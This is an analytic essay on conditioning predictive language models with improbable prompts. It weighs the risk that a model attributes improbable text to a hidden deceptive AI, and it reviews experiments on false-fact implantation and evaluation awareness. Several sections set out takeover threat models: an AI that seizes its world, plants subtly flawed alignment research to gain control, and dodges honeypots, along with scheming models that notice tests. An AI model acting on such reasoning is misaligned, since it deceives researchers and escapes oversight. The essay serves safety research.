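A model might define its data source in fixed, physical terms, such as whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. It can be uncertain about how the scraping software works, but it assigns probability only to physical processes of this kind. It could even treat simulations as common without changing its predictions, because a simulated website is a different website from the one it predicts.

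Alternatively, a model might infer the source of its data from the data itself. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a "general inductor". It keeps many hypotheses about the source, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and averages their predictions. The standard idealization is Solomonoff induction, which covers every process a computer program could carry out and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Some of these processes are simulations, so the general inductor has to give them some weight.

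An improbable prompt can greatly increase the weight a general inductor gives to a simulation. Suppose the inductor assigns 99 percent to real websites and 1 percent to a simulation whose operators would certainly produce the documents in the prompt. If the documents had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on the real websites, the odds become 0.01 to 0.000099, or about 100 to 1 in favor of the simulation. Given the same prompt, a model with a fixed idea of its source would still predict the websites. These figures are invented, and the assumption that the operators would certainly produce the documents strongly favors the simulation. If the operators had no interest in the prompt, the simulation would gain little or no advantage.

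No additional document can rule out a simulation, because the simulation's operators could produce that document too. A user can make a hidden AI less likely by setting the scene in a time before anyone could have built one, but Hubinger and colleagues see no equivalent for simulations, since a simulation can be set in 1950 as easily as in 2026. The model's prior probability of a simulation therefore sets another limit on how improbable a prompt can safely be.

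Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model with a fixed, physical idea of its source, but they are not confident that training would produce one. A model can do well in training without considering simulations, so it might never devote any capacity to them. But if it learns a very general method of searching for explanations, it will find simulations among them. A predictor that uses such a general method may also be the simplest kind to specify, because a fixed idea of the source requires extra information about which sources count. They think confidence about the outcome would probably require tools for inspecting what the model has learned.

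An early version of this worry came from the commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* who suspected a deceptive AI behind strange histories. The commenter argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that it gives too much weight to worlds where a hostile agent controls the observations. Jermyn disagreed, replying that a language model gets its prior from its training data and that he saw no reason for it to favor short descriptions. If he is right, a model would give weight to simulations mainly to the extent that its training data supported them. Neither side has evidence from the internals of a real model, so the simulation explanation, one of the most dangerous on the list, also remains the most speculative.

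The people in the described world might also conclude that somebody is simulating them. This problem concerns what the predicted people believe, which is separate from what the predictor takes its data source to be. Hubinger and colleagues imagine running a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The questions might make it obvious to the predicted Gates that somebody was using his answers to run a company. He could then infer that he was in a simulation, and it isn't clear how he would react. Some people in our world already believe that they live in a simulation, and predicting them accurately does no harm. The belief becomes a problem when the prompt gives the predicted people evidence that real people lack, and they start answering the user instead of doing their work.

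### What it costs to rule out a joke

Corroboration can help rule out fiction, hoaxes and bad papers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations of the textbook on several days other than April 1. A user could also include detailed technical reviews, reports from reliable newspapers, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers, which show that the holder of a secret key approved the text. Hubinger and colleagues expect enough of these observations to solve the problem of fiction in the long run.

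Jermyn uses corroboration to make Confused Alice less likely. He first adds Alice's proofs of 132 theorems to the prompt, which an incompetent person couldn't have produced. Since the user has to supply these proofs, they can show only that Alice matches the best human mathematicians. In a stronger version, Alice has solved 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user no longer needs to know the proofs but must trust the checkers. Jermyn acknowledges that an Alice who had taken over the world could have manipulated all ten. He suggests asking the predicted Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently, which would test her mathematics but not her intentions.

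Signatures, like the factors of RSA-2048, are useful because they are easy to check and hard to forge. This also makes them hard for a user to supply, since a user can't produce a valid signature from a well-known researcher unless the researcher agrees to sign a false statement. If the model can check signatures, it can tell from a forged one that the prompt is false. If it can't, the signature is just a string of characters that a joker could also have typed.

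Corroboration also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining explanations. Suppose a prompt could be fiction, the work of people in an AI-free world, or the work of a hidden AI. Each explanation has an unnormalized weight, equal to its prior probability times the probability that it would produce everything in the prompt. Dividing a weight by the sum of all three gives that explanation's probability. The weights in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real model.

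| Explanation | Weight before | Probability before | Weight after corroboration | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.0005 | 82% | 0.0000005 | 1% |
| Human route | 0.0001 | 16% | 0.00005 | 83% |
| Hidden AI | 0.00001 | 2% | 0.00001 | 17% |

The corroboration cuts the weight of the fiction explanation a thousandfold, because hardly any jokes receive months of technical review. It halves the weight of the explanation that humans made the breakthrough, because even a real breakthrough might not receive all those reviews and signatures. It doesn't change the weight of the hidden-AI explanation, assuming an AI able to write the paper could also arrange the reviews.

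The prompt is now much better for the user, since the chance of getting a human paper has risen from 16 to 83 percent. But the chance of getting a hidden AI's paper has risen tenfold, although none of the new evidence favored the AI in absolute terms. Fiction had held most of the probability, and excluding it shifted that probability to the other two explanations. This alone would have raised the hidden AI's probability to 9 percent, even if the reviews had not weakened the human route. The rest of the increase came from the reviews halving the human route's weight.

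A second round of reviews could make things worse. If it cut the remaining fiction tenfold and halved the human route again, fiction would fall to about 0.1 percent, but the human route would also fall, to 71 percent, and the hidden AI would rise to 29 percent. Write F and A for the weights of fiction and the hidden AI before a round of corroboration, and let r and s be the fractions of the fiction and human weights that survive it. The human route becomes more probable only if

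s > (rF + A) / (F + A)

For the first round, the right side is about 0.02, so the reviews were worth adding if real human papers had more than a 2 percent chance of receiving them. For the second, it is about 0.96. When little fiction is left to remove, a check is worth adding only if real human papers would almost certainly pass it.

The same arithmetic shows why the distinction between useless and dangerous explanations matters. A hidden AI was one-tenth as likely as a human author before corroboration and one-fifth as likely afterward. A user who can easily recognize a joke might therefore do better to leave out the reviews, draw several continuations and discard the jokes. This would work much less well against fraudulent papers, because they are written to look sound.

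Because added conditions can make a hidden AI more likely in this way, Jermyn concluded in a comment exchange on James Lucassen's strategy post that one should use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen tentatively agreed, but he wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the strategy they were discussing, since cases more complicated than his toy example might offer some benefit without a drawback.

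### A past that contradicts the record

A user who wants to avoid future AIs might set the prompt in the past. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, consider a prompt in which a nuclear war happened in 2020. But if a model is trained on data up to 2022, that data shows that no such war happened, because it includes two more years of news, sports results and restaurant reviews from the cities that were supposedly destroyed.

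A prompt that contradicts known facts poses a more serious difficulty than one that is only improbable. When a prompt describes surprisingly good research in the present, a model can make it less surprising by inferring that unspecified parts of the world are different too. Hubinger and colleagues mention this as a possible limit on how strange the predictions become. But no such inference can reconcile a nuclear war in 2020 with the ordinary newspapers of 2021.

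The model might interpret the prompt as a request for alternative history and work out what would have followed. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it could instead treat the world as fictional, or infer that deceptive superintelligences manipulated the past. The fictional explanation has an advantage because alternative history is an established genre. The manipulation explanation requires an AI to have faked either the reports of the war or the later records of peace. Deception on that scale is far-fetched, but it can still be more probable than a literal reading of the prompt, which is contradictory.

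A second report of the war makes a simple error less likely, but it contradicts the same records as the first, so corroboration helps little. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that a small model with no special training recognized false facts in its prompt as false and named the prompt as their source. Training the model on thousands of invented facts raised the rate at which it treated new ones as its own knowledge from 0.09 to 0.86.

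Jermyn's Patient Research prompt has the same weakness. It begins with a ban on machine learning research in 2000, but the training data of any modern language model contain a great deal of machine learning research published since then. A ban starting in 2030 would not contradict anything in that data, but it would leave more time for somebody to build a hidden AI first.

A model may condition on the altered past and still treat its own existence as fixed. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model aware of its own situation could do this and predict only histories that lead to its creation. In such a history, the war would still happen in 2020, but survivors would later build a large language model.

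## Whether a hidden AI would exist and would write the paper

The 91 percent probability of a hidden AI came from three numbers: a prior of 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would write the paper, and complete certainty that a hidden AI would. The last is the strongest assumption. An AI could exist undetected in the described world for centuries and never write anything like the requested paper, because it doesn't care about the subject or doesn't know that anyone wants the paper.

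The danger depends on four claims about the AI that the predictor has in mind:

- A capable AI could be hiding in the described world at the date in the prompt.
- It would want somebody to read this text.
- It could foresee what prompters will ask for and make its world match.
- Its text would harm the people who use it.

Three of the four claims affect how probable a hidden AI is, and a weakness in any of them can cancel much of the effect of an improbable prompt. The claim about harm affects only how much a user should mind a hidden AI.

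### The argument about a world without simulations

Jermyn's question of why a scheming AI should be more likely than people doing something strange came up in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, during a discussion of a particular prompt. A commenter pointed out that the researchers in the described world resemble us, so they would probably want to consult a predictive model too. The commenter expected that forbidding this would lead to odd behavior. Jermyn didn't mind the oddness. He guessed that a world without simulations would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which would look peculiar but wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from solving alignment.

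The commenter thought a recent takeover by a deceptive AI was more likely, and feared that we would let the AI copy itself into our world. The commenter reasoned that a predictor is unsure about the past as well as the future, so if a described future is very unlikely to follow from the present as we understand it, more of its probability comes from other pasts. Some of those pasts are harmless, like the religious one, but the commenter suspected that almost all were dangerous, and wanted to simulate only worlds that are reasonably probable given today's world.

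Jermyn replied with his question and his doubt that a trained model favors short descriptions. His follow-up post of July 21, 2022, *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, is much closer to the commenter's view. He considers a prompt in which researchers never query generative models, and accepts that the model might infer that a deceptive AI is manipulating the world to keep them from doing so. He expects the same explanation to dominate if a prompt contains many unlikely and strongly correlated changes in human values and society.

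The word "correlated" matters because a single hidden planner explains several coincidences at once. Suppose a prompt describes five changes, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening by itself. If they are unrelated, the probability that people produce all five is 1 in 100,000. If the prior probability of a hidden AI is 0.001, and such an AI would certainly arrange all five changes, then the probability of a hidden AI given those changes is 99 percent.

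But a religion could also explain the five changes. If a suitable religious movement has a 1 in 200 chance of arising and would bring about each change with a probability of 0.8, people produce all five with a probability of about 0.0016, and the probability of a hidden AI drops to 38 percent. So Jermyn's first guess was a reasonable kind of answer, because a strange society is much less suspicious if its members have one understandable reason for all their strange behavior.

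### How probable the hidden AI is to begin with

The prior probability of a hidden AI depends heavily on the date. In *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, Jermyn thinks there is a "decent chance" that the world 50 years from now will contain a deceptive AI, but that the risk is small if a user asks for only the next five years of research, and that asking for less reduces it further.

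An early date lowers the prior probability of a hidden AI, but it also makes people less able to write a modern paper. If the predictor's prior for a hidden AI in 1950 were one in a billion, a paper with a 1 in 10,000 chance of human authorship would raise that probability to only about 1 in 100,000. If the chance of human authorship were instead 1 in 100 million, the probability of a hidden AI would rise to about 9 percent. An early date helps the user only if it reduces the AI's chances by a larger factor than it reduces people's.

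The user and the model can also start from different assumptions. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that our own world contains no manipulative AI, because if it does, we have already lost. This is a sensible way to choose between plans, but it doesn't determine the relevant number, which is the probability the model assigns to a hidden AI when none exists. A very knowledgeable model might assign a far lower probability than most people would, at least for a described world that closely resembles ours. A model that knows less about events would have less reason to rule the AI out.

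Even a model with extensive knowledge can only infer the state of the world from its data. Lucassen and Hubinger note in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* that an AI that wants to stay hidden can keep its presence off the internet. Suppose that 1,000 of a million possible worlds contain a hidden AI, and that 900 of these AIs would leave traces online. A model that finds no traces can rule out those 900 worlds, which lowers the probability of a hidden AI to about 1 in 10,000. Searching the same internet further won't lower it again, because the remaining 100 AIs leave no traces there.

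Careful hiding also makes repeated prompting more dangerous. If the model could tell for sure whether an AI was present, a user who sampled 20 papers for the same world would get either 20 human papers or 20 AI papers. If the model remains unsure and gives the AI a 5 percent chance, each paper independently has that chance of coming from the AI, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 64 percent.

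Reports of AI agents acting without authorization could raise the prior that a hidden AI exists in models trained on them. A report that an agent had escaped from a test environment would be good evidence that AI systems sometimes do things their developers never approved. It would be much weaker evidence that an AI can stay hidden, since somebody caught the agent. It would also suggest that there are cases nobody caught, but their number depends on the detection rate. Nine reported incidents suggest one undetected incident if investigators find 90% of incidents, but 81 if they find only 10%.

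How capable the hidden AI must be depends on the prompt. To write a paper and publish it under a person's name, an AI needs mathematical ability and a willing accomplice. To fake Jermyn's 2,000-year ban, it would need to control a civilization. An escaped agent is some evidence that the first kind of AI exists, but almost no evidence for the second. Adding an elaborate history to a prompt therefore reduces the number of AIs that could be responsible, although it may reduce the chance of human authorship even more.

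### Why an AI would write for readers in another world

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes a hypothetical AI that has taken over its world and spends a thousand years getting humans to produce fake alignment research, in the hope that people in another world will read it and build an AI to its design. An AI that already controls its world has no obvious use for such research, but the post names three possible motives, each of which gives the AI a reason to care about readers it can never meet.

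**It suspects that it is in a simulation.** The AI might think that a computer elsewhere is predicting its world and that somebody is reading the predictions. If so, its textbook is a message to the people outside. Even a slight suspicion could be enough to motivate this. Suppose the AI gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being true and values influence over the outside world as highly as everything it already controls. It should then be willing to use up to a millionth of its resources on the message. If it controls several galaxies, keeping up a pretense on one planet for a thousand years would take less than that.

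It is unclear why the hidden AI would suspect that it is being simulated. It can't treat the strangeness of its history as evidence, as people living in that history might, because it arranged the strangeness itself. It also has to guess what the readers want. They might be testing whether it is trustworthy, in which case a harmful textbook would show that it isn't.

Jermyn ran into this problem with his honeypots, the prompts that offer a hostile AI an advantage if it reveals itself. In one, humanity promises to hand over its military hardware to any AI that passes a benchmark. Jermyn worried that an AI might find such a surrender suspicious and decide in advance never to accept one, so that nobody could use a predictive model to screen it out. But he also saw a limit to this caution, because an AI that turned down every chance to gain at human expense would behave exactly like a safe one.

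**It cooperates with agents in other worlds.** This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason in much the same way but want different things and are too far apart ever to communicate. Each could greatly help another while giving up little. Because they reason alike, an agent's decision to help or refuse is evidence that the others will decide the same. An agent may therefore help a distant stranger because it would rather live in a universe where agents like itself help one another. On this view, the hidden AI writes a text that gives some other AI a foothold in our world, and expects AIs elsewhere to do the same for its own goals.

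Many decision theorists would reject the reasoning. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and the AI's choice causes nothing on the far side of the universe. Even an AI that accepts the reasoning needs to believe that the distant agents resemble it closely enough. It also isn't clear why the bargain should exclude humans. If the AI is prepared to help agents with many different goals, human goals could be among them, and a textbook that ruins a human civilization would work against those goals.

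**The AI expects to gain in worlds where it doesn't exist.** The post calls this a counterfactual mugging, after a puzzle in which a highly reliable predictor of your behavior tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, from an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying only loses you money.

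For the hidden AI, heads is the world where it exists and tails is a world where nobody built it. In the tails world, people ask a language model for a textbook from an AI-free history. If the AI is the sort that would fake such a textbook, a good predictor will account for this and may write the fake. The AI thus keeps up a pretense for a thousand years in its own world to gain influence in a world that doesn't contain it. It can have this motive without suspecting that it is in a simulation.

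The AI would have to stick to a policy after learning that it cannot benefit from it, and people disagree about whether anyone should do that even in the $100 case. It would also have to care what happens in worlds that, from its point of view, didn't come about. An AI that wants only to fill its actual surroundings with paperclips would not pay the $100.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that many malign superintelligences probably wouldn't care about fooling us. They argue that the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor has learned this. They also argue that the task is easy, since such an AI only has to publish some alignment work that would manipulate us if a present-day model showed it to us. This argument shows that the probability of a hidden AI writing the paper is above zero, but not that it is close to one, and the result of the calculation depends heavily on how high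 it is.

In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn considers an AI that misbehaves only when a scrambled version of the day's date ends in a certain string of characters. Nobody could rule out such an AI by testing, but his intuition was that the weirder these AIs get, the less likely they must be compared with the honest researcher the user asked for. This counts against an AI that fakes a millennium of scholarship for readers in a world where it doesn't exist, since such an AI is fairly weird.

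The list omits a more ordinary motive. An AI that has not yet taken over could publish flawed safety research to get the people around it to build something it can control. It would need no theory about other worlds, and the same text might have the same effect on us. But this motive makes sense only before the takeover, when the AI can't yet stage a global ban, so the motive explains a surprising paper much better than a surprising history.

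### Malign priors and their critics

The idea that agents might manipulate a predictor from inside its own hypotheses is older than these posts. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu sets out an argument he credits to Paul Christiano. The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each additional bit in its description, so a program 20 bits shorter than another gets about a million times as much weight.

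A short program can specify the laws of a universe, and some universes will contain intelligent agents. If these agents realize that somebody elsewhere makes decisions with the Solomonoff prior, they have an incentive to influence that prior. They can produce data that matches that person's observations until an important decision is at stake, then departs from them. The hidden AI in Lucassen and Hubinger's post has much the same incentive, though it exists in the world the prompt describes rather than in a separate universe.

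Jermyn's doubt about short descriptions is a good reply to any version of the argument in which the agents gain their advantage from simplicity. It may not be enough, because a later forum post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the conclusion depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be reached by a more general argument. If so, a trained model could be vulnerable without any preference for short programs, provided it gives significant weight to the possibility that agents are trying to influence it. That depends on the model's training, so the general argument can't establish it for a particular model.

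*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes coming to take the argument more seriously after noticing that Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer. This seems to be a mistake, since anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, and the mistake might give hostile agents an opening. The post still expresses many reservations about whether the attack works. The opening looks narrower for a language model, because its training data contain a great deal of discussion of language models and the computers that run them.

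A commenter under the same post thought it unlikely that anyone was simulating them with hostile intent, and suspected that the problem had more to do with decisions than with beliefs. If you refuse to do what the simulators want, they have no reason to simulate you. A pure predictor can't adopt this policy because it only gives its best estimate, but its users can. If they reliably threw away any research that an AI could have planted, an AI that understood this would gain nothing by planting it, and a predictor that took this into account would have less reason to expect planted research. But the users would also lose the papers they wanted.

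The hidden AI would have to want readers in another world and also guess what they will ask for. It would have a vast number of worlds to choose from, and a text that suits one request would be useless for most other requests.

### Guessing what the prompt will say

When Jermyn reread *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, he was struck by how much the argument depended on the AI being almost certain to match the prompt. Let q again be the probability that a hidden AI would produce everything in the prompt, including the paper. The table keeps the prior probability of a hidden AI at 0.001 and the chance that humans would produce the same text at 1 in 10,000, as in the 91 percent case.

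| Chance that a hidden AI would produce the text (q) | Probability of a hidden AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% |

Mild skepticism is enough to give a value of 0.01. For example, one hidden AI in ten might have any motive to write for outside readers, and an AI with that motive might match a given prompt one time in ten. In the last row, the AI is no more likely than people to produce the text, so the probability stays at the prior.

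A low q doesn't make every prompt safe. Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that if the AI is less than certain to match the observations, the same argument holds, but users can safely condition on correspondingly less probable events. With q at 0.01, a user can ask for something 100 times less likely before the probability reaches 91 percent again. That is a large margin for a single surprising theorem, but a prompt describing a long, detailed history quickly uses it up.

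How well an AI could foresee the request depends partly on when the described history departs from ours. An AI that appears in 2040 could have read the forum posts in which people propose asking for a thousand years of alignment research. In Jermyn's Patient Research prompt, the ban begins in 2000, before anyone had written those posts. An AI in that world would have to work out for itself that people in another history might build text predictors and ask them for a textbook.

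A hidden AI that steers a real civilization only has to arrange the details that people wouldn't have produced anyway. People there still quarrel over office space in committees and write their own minutes. Such minutes therefore don't rule out a hidden AI, even if an AI would hardly bother to fake them.

In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn suggested making the request harder to guess by having users draw up ten equally good strategies and pick one at random. The AI could then do no better than guess, so q would be at most 0.1. There might even be 1,000 different weather patterns that would each push the described world's politics in a helpful direction.

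Lucassen replied with an example that makes randomizing much less appealing, because asking for something less specific works just as well. Suppose there are four helpful events, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 1/8 chance of happening naturally. If the user picks one at random, an AI would guess the right one a quarter of the time, so the odds in favor of an AI double, because 1/4 is twice 1/8. If the user instead asks for a world where any one of the four happens, the natural chance is 1/2 and an AI could guarantee it, so the odds also double.

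The result holds for any number of such events. With k of them, each with natural probability x, the random choice multiplies the odds by (1/k)/x, or 1/(kx), where kx is the natural probability that one of them happens. As Lucassen noted, the events have to be mutually exclusive, because otherwise the AI might arrange several at once and guess correctly more often. Randomization therefore doesn't defeat an AI that knows the user's list. This conclusion depends on the post's assumption that the AI has thought of the user and knows the list.

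### When the hidden author's paper is good

The same post treats a manipulated text as fatal because it assumes that the AI can predict which parts of its world we will read and use them to manipulate us extremely effectively. Hubinger and colleagues also treat looking at what a model predicts a malign superintelligence would say as always fatal. They adopt this mostly as a working assumption, to focus on ways of avoiding such text. The assumption is a cautious basis for planning, but neither work demonstrates that it is true.

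Jermyn describes a more ordinary danger in *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*. The AI poses as a human who does excellent alignment research, but the research contains a subtle flaw. When somebody builds an AI based on this research, the hidden AI gets control. In this version, reading the paper does no harm, and people have a chance to find the flaw before they build anything.

A hidden AI might also have written a good paper. In a world that bans AI, this would most naturally happen if somebody broke the ban. For example, a laboratory might secretly run an AI that proves a theorem, and the director might publish the proof under her own name. She would want to hide the AI because it is illegal, but she would have no reason to sabotage the proof.

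The share of harmful papers depends on how many hidden AIs of each kind would write the paper. Suppose there are 100 hidden AIs, and ten of them want to deceive outside readers and would certainly produce the paper. If the other 90 are indifferent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of producing it, 92 percent of the papers come from deceivers. If the other 90 work in secret for people who want publications, and each has an even chance of producing it, the deceivers' share is 18 percent. A prompt for a proof of a famous conjecture gives many people a reason to cheat. A prompt for instructions on how to build a safe superintelligence, in a world that has banned AI for centuries, would appeal more to an AI that wants somebody to follow them.

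Friendly AIs could also try to reach us. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question whether this helps enough to be worth considering. It may not, because a friendly AI that announced itself would contradict the prompt, which leaves only friendly AIs that deceive their own societies. Some might do so for a good enough cause, but an AI willing to fool everyone around it for centuries is less likely to be one we would trust.

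### A world where research is further along

All these calculations compare the probability that a hidden AI wrote the paper with a fixed probability that humans did. But the human probability would be higher if, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, the model infers a world where alignment research is further along, perhaps because the field began earlier or attracted more people.

Suppose that researchers as we know them have a one in a million chance of producing the paper this year. Suppose also that the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that the field is a decade ahead in some way the prompt doesn't mention, and that researchers in such a field would have a 1 in 20 chance. This adds 0.00005 to the probability that people would write the paper, making it about 50 times as large. With the prior at 0.001 and q at 0.01, the probability of a hidden AI falls from 91 to 16 percent. If the AI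 were certain to produce the paper, the probability would fall only from 99.9 to 95 percent. The benign explanation therefore matters most when the AI's motives and foresight are already in doubt.

It also works only if the model can change the past. A user who fills the prompt with real news about the current state of the field, to make it look authentic, rules out the possibility that the field is ahead. The training data may do the same. *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* gives the example of a model that is supposed to predict a history without the industrial revolution, but whose predictions drift back toward industry and airplanes because its training data are full of them. A model with this tendency might treat the extraordinary paper as real and still describe the field exactly as it is today, leaving only luck or a hidden author to explain the paper.

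## What language models have been observed to do with improbable prompts

Nobody has measured the probabilities in these calculations, but experiments have tested parts of the reasoning behind them. To write the paper as a hidden AI would, a model has to treat the prompt as evidence about a world, infer that people there were unlikely to write such a paper, give weight to the possibility of an AI author, and predict what that author would write. It could also fail to take the first step, by treating the documents as fiction or a test.

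### Early trials with GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues tried a handful of prompts on versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the trial mentioned earlier, the model attributed its own article on the future of AI to "an AI writer". They took this to imply that, by the end of the article, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author, which they found very concerning. But any journalist could have written the article, which was a bland survey of job losses and other worries. So the trial shows that a model can name an AI as the author of a text, but not that it did so because a human author was improbable.

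The result also didn't last. Hubinger and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same text. It did on the first day, but the text was different when they came back later, presumably because OpenAI had changed the model.

In another trial, closer to an improbable request, Hubinger and colleagues gave the model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model produced a statement of regret that no single solution exists, followed by general advice about defining an AI's goals. They then added the words "ARC Technical Report" to the heading. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. With the new heading, the model produced an announcement of a full solution and a list of what the report would cover, but the sample stops before any solution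 appears.

Neither text introduced an AI author. With the plain heading, the model seems to have produced the most likely kind of article with that title, one that discusses the problem without solving it. This fits the earlier point that a title alone leaves the chance of human authorship fairly high. With the ARC label, the text claims success, but Hubinger and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution.

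Each sample came from the first attempt, so the samples weren't cherry-picked, though they could still reflect luck. An earlier draft of the paper included an example with a future date instead of the ARC label, but the team removed it after further trials did not clearly show that the date had an effect. They also tried some of the prompts on a version of the model without fine-tuning, but at temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or recited memorized passages.

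In the trials on dates, Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing in the text indicated the year. This looks like a false-premise explanation, but the model could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a story about midterm elections in a year that had none, and one about snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, but they gave no counts.

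In *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023), ChatGPT was too lenient about news from after its training period. It rated 53 percent of these later statements true or mostly true, while human fact-checkers rated about 72 percent of them false or worse. ChatGPT had rated slightly more statements from its training period, 58 percent, as true or mostly true. This difference does not show that the model distrusts news from after its cutoff, because the human fact-checkers also judged the later statements much more harshly than the earlier ones.

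### Which false facts a model accepts

A user who fabricates documents from an AI-free world wants the model to accept a large falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how well a model can be made to accept 24 smaller ones. Some were events set after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were technical, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, or absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers tried to implant each falsehood in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by writing persuasive prompts, editing the model's weights, and training it on 40,000 invented documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

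A prompt was enough to make the model use most of the false facts in practical tasks. But it often reverted to the truth when the team told it to rely on common sense, or when a second model argued against the false fact over several turns. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, too, a small model recognized false facts in its prompt as false. Training on documents worked much better, with most facts implanted this way withstanding the same challenges. In another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

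The absurd facts stayed fragile even after training. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. In a smaller model, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They missed all the events from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent an implausible implanted fact somewhat like a supposition.

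These experiments test whether a model accepts the premise of a prompt, and the results broadly fit the Bayesian account. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well a fact took hold. Training may also simply need more examples to overwrite something a model has read thousands of times. Under either explanation, a ban on AI that starts in 2030 resembles the facts that were easiest to implant, while a ban in 2000 contradicts the whole record of machine learning since then. Slocum and colleagues caution that they implanted isolated facts, and an AI-free world needs many connected ones.

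When the team asked the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, the ratings predicted success much less well than the probabilities did. Asking a model how likely an event is before writing a prompt that conditions on it may therefore give a poor estimate of the relevant probability. The team also rewrote the invented documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or nobody at all, and this made no clear difference to how firmly the fact took hold. An ideal reasoner would give more weight to a reliable source. If credibility also has no effect in a prompt, endorsements by respected researchers will do less to exclude jokes than the earlier arithmetic implied.

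### Noticing a test

Models sometimes explain an odd passage as a joke or a test without any hint from the user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus found an out-of-place passage while searching a long text and speculated that somebody had inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". This is a false-premise explanation, and the guess was correct.

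Li and colleagues measured how well newer models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. Each model was judged by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript higher than a random real one, so guessing would produce 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

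A good part of this ability may depend on style. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding conversations with different AI systems. On average, they classed conversations with Claude Opus as tests 41 percent of the time and those with Gemini 60 percent of the time, although none were tests. The system that wrote the transcript accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the scores. Replacing up to nine of the last messages in each conversation didn't remove the effect. A fabricated set of treaty documents might therefore fail to convince a model because of its author's style, even if the treaty is plausible.

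The transcripts don't vary in how improbable their events are, so the study can't show that improbability makes a model suspect a test. It also measures whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite other work on unprompted suspicion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its scheming runs. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1 percent of the time, but they may have noticed without saying so.

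A model can also recognize a test question without concluding that anyone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) grades these two beliefs separately, and doesn't credit a model with either one merely because a prompt seems artificial. If a model given a prompt from an AI-free world takes the treaty documents for an exercise from a collection, it might continue with the next exercise. If it thinks somebody is examining it, it might write what it expects the examiner to approve of.

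### A date that goes only skin deep

Setting a prompt in 1950 reduces the probability of a hidden AI only if the model treats 1950 as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that a model can encode two different current years at once. They gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past form, such as "was", or a present or future form, such as "will". The first year for which the past form was no longer more likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 models without fine-tuning, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. They also asked models directly what year it was.

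When a prompt stated a different year, the models repeated it in 94.6 percent of cases, across 351 target years. But the year implied by their verb tenses moved to the target in only 1.7 percent. So a model told that it is 1950 would probably give 1950 as the date and still continue "In 1990 there" with "was". Fine-tuning on documents with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Edits to the weights could change either the stated year or the implied year, but an edit that changed one didn't change the other.

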